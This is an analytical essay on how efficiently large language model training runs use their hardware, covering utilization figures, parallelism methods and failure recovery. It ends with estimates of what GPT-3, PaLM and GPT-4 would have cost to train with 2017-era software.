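The improvement from 2021 to 2022 is larger than it appears in the table, because the 2021 figure of 52% counts recomputed arithmetic. Without it, the MFU is about 39%. The earlier runs also recomputed activations, so their MFU may be lower than the share in the table. Shoeybi and colleagues' single-GPU program reached 39 TFLOP/s on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Splitting a model seven times larger across GPUs, and training 64 copies of it, reduced the speed per GPU by about a quarter, to 76% of what perfect scaling would give.

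*Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (Hagemann, Weinbach and colleagues, 2023) tested many combinations of these methods on up to 256 A100s. The highest MFU was 70.5%, for a 13-billion-parameter model that was not split. FlashAttention and a fused normalization kernel saved enough memory for the weights to fit on one GPU, with only the optimizer values divided among GPUs. In general, training was fastest with one sequence per piece and the least model parallelism that fitted in memory. Each test lasted only ten training steps, so the figures don't include the interruptions of a long run.

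These tests also show that the techniques depend on one another. Without FlashAttention, every model above 13 billion parameters needed recomputation. Removing a kernel could thus force a team to recompute activations or split the model further, and so lose more time than the kernel saves directly.

### Expert parallelism

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, like Shazeer and colleagues' 2017 model. Expert parallelism places whole experts on different chips. Each chip sends its tokens to the chips that hold their experts, which then send back the results. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can spread a model over more chips than tensor parallelism can. If each token goes to k experts, a chip sends at most k copies of each of its tokens, however many chips share the experts. With tensor parallelism, if the number of tokens per chip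 stays the same, the traffic per chip keeps growing as the group gets larger.

In the largest test, Nvidia trained a model with 2 trillion parameters, of which each token uses 130 billion. Each layer has 512 experts, 10 of them active per token. The training ran on 12,288 GB300 GPUs, with the experts spread over groups of 64 GPUs and no pipeline. The GPUs averaged 1,060 TFLOP/s each, or 13 million TFLOP/s in total. Increasing the number of GPUs from 4,096 to 12,288 lowered the speed of each by only 2%.

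The program divides the weights further in the same way as ZeRO's last stage, but it collects them separately for each matrix multiplication and starts early enough for most to arrive in time. Fan and colleagues compared their method with a carefully tuned pipeline on 256 to 1,024 GPUs, using a version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with about half its layers. Their method was 1.27 to 1.31 times as fast but used 29–48% more memory. It was faster mainly because the pipeline's last stage had 20% more work than the average, so the other stages had to wait for it. The first stage spent 29% of its time on waiting and transfers, whereas the usual formula for equal stages predicts 4.5%. With batches eight times as large, the speed advantage shrank from 26% to 16%.

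Larger chip memories helped make the pipeline unnecessary. A GB300 has about 298 gigabytes of memory, nine times as much as each V100 in the GPT-3 calculation. At 16 bytes per parameter, the 2-trillion-parameter model would fill 108 GB300s, compared with 88 V100s for GPT-3, although it has 11 times as many parameters.

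## How much of the hardware large runs actually use

Splitting a model well across chips keeps more of them busy, but no disclosed large run has used much more than half of its chips' peak throughput. Published MFU figures range from about 20% to 55% and have not risen steadily. Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model that the company Reflection described in November 2026, had a steady MFU of 21%, the same as GPT-3's in 2020. *EngGPT2* (2026) also reports 21%, for a much smaller run.

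| Model | Year | Chips | MFU | Who calculated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | V100s | 21% | Google |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 2021 | 4,096 TPU v3 | 32% | Google |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Nvidia and Microsoft) | 2022 | 2,240 A100s | 30% | Google |
| PaLM | 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4 | 46% | Developer |
| LLaMA 65B (Meta) | 2023 | 2,048 A100s | 49% | Hagemann and colleagues |
| MegaScale's 175-billion-parameter test model (ByteDance) | 2024 | 12,288 GPUs of the A100's generation | 55% | Developer |
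| Llama 3 405B (Meta) | 2024 | 8,192–16,384 H100s | 38–43% | Developer |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 2,048 H800s | 39% or 44% | Developer |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta) | 2025 | About 32,000 GPUs | 39% | Inferred from Meta's reported speed |
| EngGPT2 | 2026 | Up to 512 A100s | 21% | Developer |
| Beam | 2026 | 6,144 GB300s | 21% | Developer |

In the PaLM paper, Google calculated the figures for GPT-3, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG, so they are less certain than a developer's own measurement. Hagemann and colleagues also calculated LLaMA's figure, using Meta's statement that each GPU processed around 380 tokens per second. For Llama 4 Behemoth, Meta reported 390 TFLOP/s per GPU but no percentage. If the GPUs were H100s, that is 39% of their 16-bit peak. MegaScale's 55% comes from a speed test rather than a full training run.

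PaLM's figure is not directly comparable with most of the others because PaLM computes the attention and feedforward parts of each layer in parallel instead of one after the other. In *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, Narang and Chowdhery (2022) partly credit this design for the model's efficiency, since it allowed Google's compiler to produce faster code. MegaScale's test model has the same design.

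Beam's low figure is probably also partly due to its design. It is a mixture of experts that uses only 23 billion of its parameters on each token, so it does little arithmetic for the amount of data it has to move. But the chips can do better on such models. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports 1,233 TFLOP/s per GPU with DeepSeek-V3 in a benchmark on GB300s, compared with about 470 for Beam.

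### What the percentages are measured against

The table gives two figures for DeepSeek-V3 because there are two ways to count the computation in attention. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports 43.7% counting every pair of tokens and 38.9% counting only the necessary half. Both figures are relative to the H800's BF16 peak, although the run mostly used FP8. Relative to the FP8 peak, the run reached only 19–22%, and Behemoth's 39% becomes 20%.

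Dividing by the BF16 peak makes runs in different formats easy to compare, because a higher percentage then means a faster run on the same chip. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) uses the BF16 peak for its 8-bit runs for consistency, and notes that the results are not utilization of the FP8 peak. Hu points out that the percentage can exceed 100 with 4-bit numbers. By Hu's formula, the fastest 4-bit program reached 88% of the BF16 peak but 22% of the 4-bit peak.

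Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, follow the other convention and divide by the hardware's peak speed in the number format used. In their tests of a model of GPT-3's size on H100s, MFU was 54% in BF16 and 39.5% in FP8. The FP8 run was still almost 1.5 times as fast, at about 780 TFLOP/s compared with 530.

Utilization figures also depend on whether they include recomputed arithmetic. PaLM's hardware utilization, which counts it, was 57.8%, compared with an MFU of 46%. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a run on 256 GB200s whose reported utilization rose from 26% to 33%, with no gain in speed, when engineers corrected the formula to include recomputation.

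In practice, chips can't reach 100% of their specified peak speed. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) cites 794.5 TFLOP/s as the best speed an H100 can reach on matrix multiplication alone, which is 80% of its specified BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s. The paper's training runs averaged 558 TFLOP/s, or 56% of the specified peak and 70% of the achievable speed.

### Where the rest goes

DeepSeek has published a breakdown of a training step that took 19.9 seconds on H800s, which are H100s with slower links between GPUs. The pipeline left GPUs idle for 2.06 seconds, or 10% of the step, and updating the weights took another 0.29 seconds. Since the GPUs averaged 43.7% of their 16-bit peak over the step, they must have averaged about 50% in the remaining 17.6 seconds. Most of the shortfall from peak therefore occurs while the GPUs are busy. Memory access slows simple operations, matrix multiplications run below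 peak speed, and communication slows both.

Communication takes up part of the chip as well as time. DeepSeek used up to 20 of each H800's 132 processors for it. Reflection found that the kernel for normalization, a simple operation, occupied so many processors that the communication routines could not run alongside it. Replacing that kernel shortened every training step by 10%, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. *MegaScale* reports that ByteDance raised MFU from 53.3% to 59.5% on 256 GPUs by doing more of the communication during computation.

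One slow chip can delay thousands of others, because all must finish their share of the work before the next step can begin. ByteDance found that about 0.5% of its machines were substantially slower than the rest. With eight GPUs per machine, a job on 256 GPUs has about a 15% chance of including a slow machine, while a job on 12,288 GPUs will almost certainly include several. Midday heat also slowed Meta's GPUs, causing Llama 3's training speed to vary by 1–2% with the time of day, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

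Software can also make identical chips fall out of sync. ByteDance noticed that MFU declined gradually during long runs even though the time each GPU spent on computation stayed the same. Irregular interruptions, such as Python's garbage collection, made some GPUs late to exchange gradients, and the delays grew as the run went on. Garbage collection frees unused memory, and Reflection avoids the problem by running it on every GPU at the same moment, every 50 steps.

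### Utilization over a whole run

Developers also pay for their chips while a run is stopped or repeating lost work. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) therefore calculates the hardware compute that a run consumes as

FLOP the model needs ÷ (MFU × goodput)

where goodput is the share of the run's total time that goes into steps that count toward the final model. Steps can fail to count because developers protect a run by saving its training state at intervals, in checkpoints. After a failure, training resumes from the last checkpoint and repeats everything since. Saving more often reduces the repeated work, but can itself hold up training. ByteDance's program first copies the state to the servers' main memory, which takes several seconds, and then writes it to storage while training continues.

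Meta logged 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs, or one every 2.8 hours. Of these, 47 were planned, for maintenance or configuration changes. Among the 419 unexpected ones, faulty GPUs caused 148, GPU memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35. Engineers had to intervene significantly only three times, and software handled the rest. Meta reports that useful training took up more than 90% of the time, so each interruption stopped it for less than 17 minutes on average. With an MFU of 41% during normal steps, the average over the whole period was at least 37%.

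Meta's earlier training run for OPT-175B, a model of GPT-3's size, did much worse on 992 A100s. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports that the run had over 40 interruptions in two weeks and that failures wasted 56% of the total time. That is one interruption per 350 GPU-days, compared with one per 1,900 for Llama 3. But Llama 3's cluster was more than 16 times as large, so it was interrupted three times as often.

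If those two weeks were typical, the OPT run lost nearly five hours to each interruption. If Llama 3 had lost as much time to each of its interruptions, it would have spent only about a third of its time on useful training and taken some 2.6 times as long. Faster recovery, which MFU doesn't measure, therefore helped Meta more than most of the techniques that raise MFU.

Part of the improvement comes from starting up faster. Before a run can begin or resume, its GPUs must set up communication groups. With standard software, this took ByteDance 1,047 seconds on 2,048 GPUs, and its engineers cut it to under 5 seconds. At 1,047 seconds per restart, Llama 3's 466 interruptions would have required 5.6 days of setup, even if setup took no longer on eight times as many GPUs.

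Utilization over Beam's whole run was about 13%, compared with 21% during steady training. The model has 23.4 billion active parameters and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which required about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. At peak speed, Reflection's 6,144 GPUs could have done 2.6×10^25 FLOP in the 21.9 days the run lasted. Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of those days, and excluding them raises utilization to 14%. Even without those days, the run used 1.5 times as many chip-hours as it would have needed at 21% utilization.

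Goodput was 77%, so the run lost about five days. Other use accounted for 1.7 of those days, and the main cause of the rest was 103 recoveries. At the median of 9.7 minutes each, the recoveries would have taken only 17 hours, so most of the remaining loss must come from repeated work and a few long outages. Several power failures, for example, shut down the whole cluster.

Goodput also leaves out the time lost to slow training after each restart. Training took a median of 34 minutes to return to 90% of its normal speed, and in 19 cases the run crashed again before the speed had fully recovered. For the last fifth of the steps, Reflection relaunched the run with all the fixes its engineers had made so far, and goodput rose from 73% to 92%. Some of that rise is not due to the fixes, because nearly all of the 1.7 days of other use must have come before the relaunch.

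### The dispute over 20 times and 2 times

In February 2026, Steven Byrnes and a commenter disagreed about how much this kind of engineering improves efficiency. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes guesses that optimization could make training about 20 times as efficient on fixed hardware, starting from an early, careless implementation. After engineers have spent many months making the easy gains, he guesses that the remaining factor might be about 3. Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, and he offers no measurements for either number.

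An earlier version of the post put the gain at up to 20 times. The commenter replied that utilization in published runs had varied by less than a factor of 2 in six years, from 30% for Megatron-LM in 2019 to 55% for MegaScale in 2024, so the gain was about 2 times.

Byrnes asks how much faster the same job would run on the same chips with better software, while the commenter's list compares different jobs, most of them on newer chips or larger clusters than the one before. If new hardware makes high utilization harder to reach, engineers can do a lot of useful work and utilization may not rise. The commenter recognized this, describing most optimization at scale as "treading water against communication overhead". Byrnes accepted the data and rewrote the section to separate the two comparisons.

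The commenter's factor also depends on which runs are listed. The 30% for Megatron-LM is for a small model on a single V100. GPT-3 is missing, and including its 21% would widen the range to a factor of 2.6.

On a given chip, the gain from better software is final utilization divided by initial utilization, both measured against the same peak, so the gain is limited. A team at 40% on H100s can at most double its speed without changing the number format, since the practical limit is about 80%. To end at 50% after a 20-fold gain, a team must start at 2.5%. FP32 software on an A100 would reach about 3–5% of the 16-bit peak, so a 20-fold gain is possible if the software has another serious fault, such as a badly run pipeline. On a V100, FP32 training reached 7% of the tensor-core peak in tests by Ott and colleagues, so even reaching MegaScale's 55% would be only an 8-fold gain.

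A factor of 20 therefore looks like an extreme case, and Byrnes presents it as one. He attributes a factor of only 2.5 to optimization when he compares GPT-2 with a cheap model of similar quality trained seven years later. The guess of 3 for later gains may also be somewhat high. In 2024, a year after the H100 came into wide use, a year of software updates multiplied BF16 training speed by about 1.6 in Patel and Nishball's tests, which used the same model and the same 128 GPUs.

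### A growing cluster with unchanged software

ByteDance ran one fixed version of Megatron-LM on clusters of different sizes, which shows what happens if nobody improves the software. The model had 175 billion parameters in every case:

| GPUs | Sequences per batch | MFU with Megatron-LM | MFU with MegaScale | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 768 | 53.0% | 65.3% | 1.23 |
| 1,024 | 768 | 44.7% | 59.0% | 1.32 |
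| 3,072 | 6,144 | 48.7% | 59.1% | 1.21 |
| 12,288 | 6,144 | 41.2% | 55.2% | 1.34 |

On 12,288 GPUs, utilization is 55.2% with MegaScale and 41.2% with the older Megatron-LM, a factor of 1.34, so the same training would cost about a third more with the older software. A company that moved from Megatron-LM on 256 GPUs to MegaScale on 12,288 would see utilization rise only from 53.0% to 55.2%, because the larger cluster is harder to use efficiently. Some of MegaScale's advantage comes from changes to the model, which added 5.6 percentage points in a test on 256 GPUs, so the software alone accounts for less than the full factor of 1.34.

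Utilization falls because part of each step does not get shorter as the cluster grows. With batches of 6,144 sequences, the time Megatron-LM takes for a step is close to

83,800 ÷ (number of GPUs) + 1.75 seconds

This formula matches the times for 3,072 and 12,288 GPUs and comes within about 4% of ByteDance's measurements for 6,144 and 8,192. The fixed 1.75 seconds is 6% of the step on 3,072 GPUs and 20% on 12,288. If the formula still held for 49,152 GPUs, the fixed time would be half of the step, and utilization would fall to about 25%.

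Larger batches avoid most of this loss. When ByteDance increased the batch size of a 530-billion-parameter model in proportion to the number of GPUs, Megatron-LM's MFU fell by only 1.6 percentage points as the number of GPUs rose to 11,200. Patel and Nishball likewise found that BF16 utilization for Llama 3 405B stayed at about 54% between 576 and 2,304 H100s. But developers can enlarge the batch only so far. Meta kept Llama 3's batch at 16 million tokens when it increased the number of GPUs from 8,192 to 16,384, and MFU fell from 43% to 41%.

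Growth in the cluster alone therefore hides fairly little work, perhaps a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 in these cases. Faster chips can hide more, because arithmetic speeds up more than memory and network links do. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (2026) notes that Nvidia's next chip, Vera Rubin, will have 3.5 times the FP8 throughput of the GB300 but only 1.67 times the bandwidth between nearby GPUs. If a program now spends 80% of its time on computation and 20% waiting for those links, it would run 2.9 times as fast with both improvements, and an MFU of 40% would drop to 33%.

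The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how OpenAI's GPT-3 software would have performed on the H100s that Meta used for Llama 3. At the V100's full speed, the required arithmetic would have taken 20% of GPT-3's running time. An H100 does 16-bit arithmetic 7.9 times as fast as a V100 but reads memory only 3.7 times as fast. If everything except the arithmetic sped up in line with memory, the arithmetic would take 2.5% of the original running time and the rest would take 22%, down from 80%. The program would run about four times as fast as on the V100, at 10% of the H100's peak arithmetic speed.

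Meta reached 41% utilization, so its software would run about 4 times as fast as OpenAI's on the same chip, although the two runs' utilization differs only by a factor of 2. The estimate of 4 is too high if much of the other 80% of GPT-3's training time went to matrix multiplication running below peak speed, which an H100 would speed up by more than 3.7 times.

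## Estimates for GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-4

With 2017 software, the final training run would have cost roughly 8 times as much for GPT-3, 11 times as much for PaLM and 17 times as much for GPT-4. If good engineers had spent a year improvising, all three factors would have fallen to a little over 2. Nobody seems to have published an end-to-end estimate of this kind, so these are new calculations from the inputs below, some of which are guesses.

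Two published calculations come close to showing what training would have cost with 2017 software. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* estimates how much less hardware OpenAI would have needed to train a model as good as GPT-3 four years later. It puts the gain from better use of the chips at 1.7 to 3.3 times, with 80% confidence. Because it starts from OpenAI's 2020 software, it leaves out gains made between 2017 and 2020, including those from mixed precision.

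Epoch AI's *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* covers the reverse case, old chips with modern ways of splitting a model. It finds that 16 million GTX 580s, the gaming GPUs researchers used to train the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012, could have done 10^26 FLOP in three months. The GPUs would have cost about $5 billion. GPT-4 reportedly took about a fifth of that compute, so at the same rate it would have needed 3.4 million GPUs costing $1 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the A100s OpenAI used cost about $400 million, so with modern software the much older chips would have cost only about 2.5 times as much to buy, though far more to power. But the simulated run splits each layer among 512 GPUs, which no team could have done efficiently in 2017.

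### The procedure

The calculation has seven steps:

1. Fix the model, and with it the FLOP the run needs.
2. Find the speed each chip really reached.
3. Replace it with the speed the same chip would reach in the old number format.
4. Add back the time that fused kernels saved, counting only kernels the run really used.
5. Choose a substitute for model parallelism and a number of chips, and add the time the chips would spend idle.
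6. Add the time lost to interruptions.
7. Convert the result to chip-hours, then to dollars and calendar time.

The best-known speedups can't simply be multiplied together, because they come from different models and starting points, and the techniques partly save the same time. An A100's tensor cores have 16 times its peak FP32 throughput, FlashAttention made GPT-2 train about three times as fast, and ZeRO trained some models ten times as fast as Megatron-LM. Multiplying these gives 480, which would put GPT-4's training cost at about $27 billion, far above the estimate in this section.

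Steps 4 to 6 avoid most of the overlap by measuring each loss against a run that the earlier steps have already slowed. Unfused kernels, for example, count for only the roughly 5% they add to GPT-3's run in FP32. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* takes a similar approach to gains, estimating each one as if the developer already had the others.

The idle time in step 5 follows a simple rule if the team uses a pipeline. With p chips in the chain and m pieces of the batch for each copy of the model, the run takes (m + p − 1) ÷ m times as long as it would with no idle time. The number of copies is the number of chips divided by p, so a longer chain means fewer copies and more pieces for each. The chain's length almost cancels out, and the factor is about

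1 + chips ÷ sequences per batch

A team with as many chips as sequences therefore pays double, whether the model has 10 layers or 100.

The estimates of time lost to interruptions use figures from two later training runs. Llama 3's GPUs suffered one interruption per 1,900 GPU-days, and Meta's OPT run lost nearly five hours to each interruption. At those rates, a team using 1,536 GPUs would lose about 16% of its time, so training would take about 1.2 times as long. With 384 GPUs it would lose only 4%, but with 9,216 it would lose nearly all its time, so it would first have to learn to restart within about an hour of each interruption.

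The dollar figures are less reliable than the slowdown factors. Cottier and colleagues give 90% ranges of 0.3 to 4 times their estimate for a run on GPUs and 0.2 to 5 times for one on TPUs. They checked their method on OPT-175B, which Meta logged as costing $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or $1.98 million. Their two estimates were $1.5 million, based on rental prices, and $0.7 million, based on the value the hardware lost.

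### GPT-3

GPT-3's actual training run took about 3.5 million V100-hours, at 24.6 TFLOP/s per chip. The main unknown in step 3 is how well 2017 software would have used a V100 in FP32. The original Transformer is the best evidence, but estimates of its speed vary with how the operations are counted. The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives 4.0 TFLOP/s per P100. Patterson and colleagues list 6.7 as the measured speed, while the layer-by-layer count in *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to how it fills gaps in its database, implies only 2.9.

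These speeds are 27% to 63% of the P100's peak. The same percentages of a V100's peak are 4.3 to 9.9 TFLOP/s, so using FP32 would slow GPT-3's training by a factor of between 2.5 and 5.7. In NVIDIA's *HGX A100 datasheet*, a server with eight V100s trains BERT-large on 216 sequences per second in FP32 and 822 in mixed precision, a ratio of 3.8. FP32 would slow GPT-3 less than BERT, because GPT-3's mixed-precision run had already lost time to splitting the model across GPUs, while BERT fits on one. The central case therefore keeps the factor of 3, which corresponds to 8.2 TFLOP/s, and the high case uses 3.9, which assumes that FP32 reaches 40% of its peak.

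| GPT-3 | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Unfused kernels | 1.0 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Splitting the model | 1.25 | 2.0 | 6.9 |
| Interruptions | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| **Slowdown factor** | **2.3** | **7.6** | **34** |
| V100s | 384 | 1,536 | 9,216 |
| Chip-hours | 8 million | 27 million | 120 million |
| Cost at $1.50 an hour | $12 million | $40 million | $180 million |
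| Length of the run | 2.4 years | 2.0 years | 1.5 years |

In the low case, the team finds a way to use the tensor cores from FP32 code, writes its own simple fused kernels, and accepts slower training on few GPUs. In the high case, the team is in a hurry, so it uses almost as many GPUs as OpenAI did and leaves most of them idle.

The central case relies on pipelines for large models, which came out after the 2017 cutoff. But the factor of 2 also holds for keeping the weights in main memory, an idea already published by then. A team using only mid-2017 techniques could therefore have trained GPT-3 at roughly this price, if its servers had enough memory and fast enough links.

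The next table keeps the central values for everything except the way the team splits the model:

| How the team splits GPT-3 | V100s | Factor for splitting | Total slowdown | Cost | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within and between layers, as OpenAI did | 9,216 | 1.0 | 3.8 | $20 million | 2 months |
| Pipeline | 384 | 1.25 | 4.7 | $25 million | 5 years |
| Pipeline, or weights in main memory | 1,536 | 2.0 | 7.6 | $40 million | 2 years |
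| Pipeline | 9,216 | 6.9 | 26 | $140 million | 1.1 years |
| One layer per GPU, one GPU working at a time | 96 | 96 | 360 | $1.9 billion | 1,500 years |

The last row, with no overlap between GPUs, is not a realistic option. Among the three rows above it, the team is mostly paying to finish training sooner. Going from 1,536 to 9,216 GPUs saves less than a year and costs an extra $100 million.

### PaLM

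Google trained PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, on 780 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, that takes 2.5×10^24 FLOP, about 8 times as much as GPT-3. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists the same figure. AI Impacts, a research group, gives 2.56×10^24 FLOP and says the run lasted 64 days.

The published figures don't fully explain PaLM's chip time. Google reports an MFU of 46% on 6,144 TPU v4 chips. Each chip has a peak of 275 TFLOP/s, so it averaged about 127 TFLOP/s, and the run should have needed 5.6 million chip-hours, or 38 days. If all 6,144 chips had been in use for 64 days, the total would be 9.4 million chip-hours. Interruptions and repeated work probably account for part of the gap, and Google may also have used fewer chips for some of the time. The estimates below start from the midpoint, 7.5 million chip-hours, and assume that a slower run would lose the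 same share of its time.

PaLM's cost is harder to estimate because Google doesn't sell TPUs. Cottier and colleagues estimate the cost of a TPU v4 in two ways. Manufacturing one would cost about $2,200, and a GPU of equal performance would sell for about $12,100. They take the geometric mean, about $5,200, and double it to about $10,400 to account for the server and network. By their depreciation formula, a new chip costs Google about 38 cents an hour, which puts PaLM's training run at about $3 million. That is less than GPT-3's $5.3 million, although PaLM took 8 times the compute. The estimate is lower because each TPU did five times as much work per hour as one of OpenAI's V100s, and because the GPT-3 figure is a rental price rather than an owner's cost.

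The number format affects the PaLM estimate more than anything else does. The low case uses a factor of 1.3, for the TPU's default of a single BF16 pass, and the central case uses 4.5, for the six passes that imitate FP32. PyTorch's documentation also describes an intermediate setting that uses three passes to get about 14 bits of precision, which would slow a training step by a factor of about 2.5.

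If each batch has 2,048 sequences, using a quarter, half or all of Google's chips gives splitting factors of 1.75, 2.5 and 4 respectively. Each of PaLM's layers is too big for one chip, so the team would have to cut each one into several consecutive stages, but by the rule above a longer chain makes almost no difference.

| PaLM | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | 1.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
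| Splitting the model | 1.75 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| **Slowdown factor** | **2.3** | **11** | **20** |
| TPU v4 chips | 1,536 | 3,072 | 6,144 |
| Chip-hours | 17 million | 84 million | 150 million |
| Cost to Google at 38 cents an hour | $7 million | $32 million | $58 million |
| Length of the run | 1.3 years | 3.1 years | 2.8 years |

The low case is more plausible for PaLM than for GPT-3. Google's second-generation TPU dates from 2017, and a Google team porting its programs from that year to a TPU v4 would probably have accepted the default BF16 multiplication without thinking of it as a new technique. With BF16 multiplication and the central splitting factor, PaLM's total is 3.3. The central case of 11 assumes, for all three models, that arithmetic in 2017 meant FP32, which fits Google's own chips badly.

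Three passes would be the natural compromise for a team that distrusted BF16 but could not afford full precision, which gives a total of about 6.

### GPT-4

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, training compute or chip count, so the usual figures come from leaks. *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023) draws on unnamed sources to describe a sparse model with more than a trillion parameters, trained on A100s. *GPT-4 Tokens*, a web page that reproduces leaked figures, gives a training compute of 2.15×10^25 FLOP, using about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days at an MFU of 32% to 36%.

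The agreement between these numbers is weak evidence that they are right. Dividing 2.15×10^25 FLOP by what 25,000 A100s could do at full speed in 90 to 100 days gives 32–35%, so someone may have calculated one figure from the others. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) also uses 90 to 100 days, but takes that figure from Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI says its GPT-4 estimate rests on secondhand reporting and classes it as "speculative", which means it could be wrong by a factor of 31 in either direction. Epoch AI's simulator article uses 20,000 A100s instead of 25,000.

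One detail of the leak does fit what is known about memory. According to the leak, OpenAI divided each layer among 8 GPUs and the layers among 15 groups, so 120 GPUs held one copy of the model. Even with 80 gigabytes each, those GPUs have 9.6 terabytes in total, while a trillion parameters need 16 terabytes of training state. OpenAI would therefore have needed to spread some of that state over more GPUs, and *GPT-4 Tokens* guesses that it used the first stage of ZeRO for this.

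On these figures, the run took about 57 million chip-hours, which would cost $57 million at $1 an hour. The leaked cost is $63 million at "about $1" an hour, so the price or the duration must have been slightly higher. Cottier and colleagues' estimate of $40 million counts only energy and hardware depreciation.

GPT-4's utilization figure already covers the whole run, unlike PaLM's 46%. *GPT-4 Tokens* attributes the low utilization partly to "an absurd number of failures" that required restarting training from a checkpoint. The cases below therefore make no separate adjustment for interruptions.

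An MFU of 34% is 106 TFLOP/s per A100. In FP32, an A100 running at 60% of its peak reaches 11.7 TFLOP/s, so going back to FP32 would make training 9 times slower. That alone would lengthen a run of about three months to 2.3 years and raise the bill to about half a billion dollars. If OpenAI actually used 20,000 GPUs to do the same work in the same time, each ran at 131 TFLOP/s and the slowdown factor is 11. An error in the compute estimate changes this factor only if it changes the estimated speed per chip. If the compute and the chip time are both twice as large as reported, the bill doubles but the factor stays at 9.

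NVIDIA's BERT figures suggest a slightly lower factor, 6 to 8.5. The datasheet has no FP32 result for the A100, but the chip's FP32 peak is 1.24 times the V100's and its memory is at least 1.7 times as fast. Scaling the V100's FP32 result of 216 sequences per second by these ratios gives 270 to 370 for the A100, compared with 2,274 in mixed precision. With TF32, the A100 server processed 1,260, so a team that knew to switch TF32 on would lose only a factor of 1.8.

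Fused attention probably contributed little to GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues note that the model finished training in August 2022, so a run of 90 to 100 days must have started around May, the month FlashAttention came out. The central case therefore removes only the simpler fused kernels, which adds about 3% to an FP32 run. OpenAI could have switched to FlashAttention partway through or had a similar kernel of its own, so the high case adds another 5% for attention.

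GPT-4's design would have made it easier to split than a dense model of the same size. It supposedly has 16 experts in each layer, and Shazeer and colleagues were already placing experts on different GPUs in January 2017. The 16 GPUs that hold a layer's experts can all work on the same sequence, provided the team also finds a way to share the attention step among them. The splitting factor is then about

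1 + chips ÷ (16 × sequences per batch)

OpenAI has not disclosed the batch size. If sequences were 8,192 tokens long and batches held 16 million tokens, the batch size Meta later used for Llama 3, the factor on 25,000 GPUs would be about 1.8. It would be 4 with batches of 4 million tokens and 1.2 with batches of 64 million.

| GPT-4 | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | 1.8 | 9 | 12 |
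| Unfused kernels | 1.0 | 1.03 | 1.08 |
| Splitting the model | 1.2 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| **Slowdown factor** | **2.2** | **17** | **52** |
| Chip-hours | 120 million | 950 million | 3 billion |
| Cost at $1 an hour | $120 million | $950 million | $3 billion |
| Length of the run on 25,000 A100s | 7 months | 4.3 years | 13 years |

If the team could not share the attention step among GPUs, each GPU would need its own sequence and the central splitting factor would be about 13 instead of 1.8. The team would then have done better to use far fewer GPUs and train for longer. Because GPT-4's central case assumes the step could be shared, it is more optimistic about the old software than GPT-3's.

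### Which input matters most

The GPT-3 estimate depends mostly on splitting. Between the low and high cases, the splitting factor varies 5.5-fold and the number-format factor 2.2-fold. For GPT-4 the number format matters more, varying 6.7-fold compared with 3.3-fold for splitting. PaLM resembles GPT-4. Nvidia put most of the A100's extra speed into its tensor cores, so a team that couldn't use them lost far more speed in 2022 than in 2020. Kernels never add more than 8%.

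Most of the range for the number format depends on whether the hypothetical team may use TF32, which is a setting on the A100. Turning it on and changing nothing else lowers GPT-4's central factor from 17 to 3.3 and its training cost from $950 million to about $190 million. The lower figures apply if the team would have found the setting quickly. The higher ones are right for measuring the value of low-precision training as a whole, because TF32 itself came out of work on low-precision training.

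### When a smaller model makes more sense

These totals assume that the developer trains the same model despite the higher cost. With a fixed budget, a slowdown would instead reduce the compute the developer could buy, and each company would have ended up with roughly the previous generation of model. In the central case, GPT-3's actual budget would have bought 4.2×10^22 FLOP, less than twice the 2.3×10^22 FLOP that OpenAI used to train the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. PaLM's budget would have bought about 70% of the compute used for GPT-3, and GPT-4's budget would have bought about half of the compute used for PaLM.

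Under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, the loss would be 11% higher with GPT-3's budget and 15% higher with GPT-4's. These percentages may understate the difference in usefulness, since *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* describes abilities that appear only in larger models.

The useful length of a training run is also limited. Suppose the computing speed a fixed budget can buy grows exponentially at a rate g per year, and a developer has to finish by a certain date. Starting later means less time but better chips. The total compute is proportional to e^(gs) × (T − s), where s is the starting date and T the deadline, and is highest when the run lasts 1/g years. Cottier and colleagues' rate of hardware improvement, 0.14 orders of magnitude per year, gives a limit of 3.1 years. The rate in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, 49% a year since 2023, gives 2.5 years. A developer whose budget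 is also growing does best with a much shorter run. At the 5-fold annual growth that Epoch AI reports for the compute of frontier models, the limit is about seven months.

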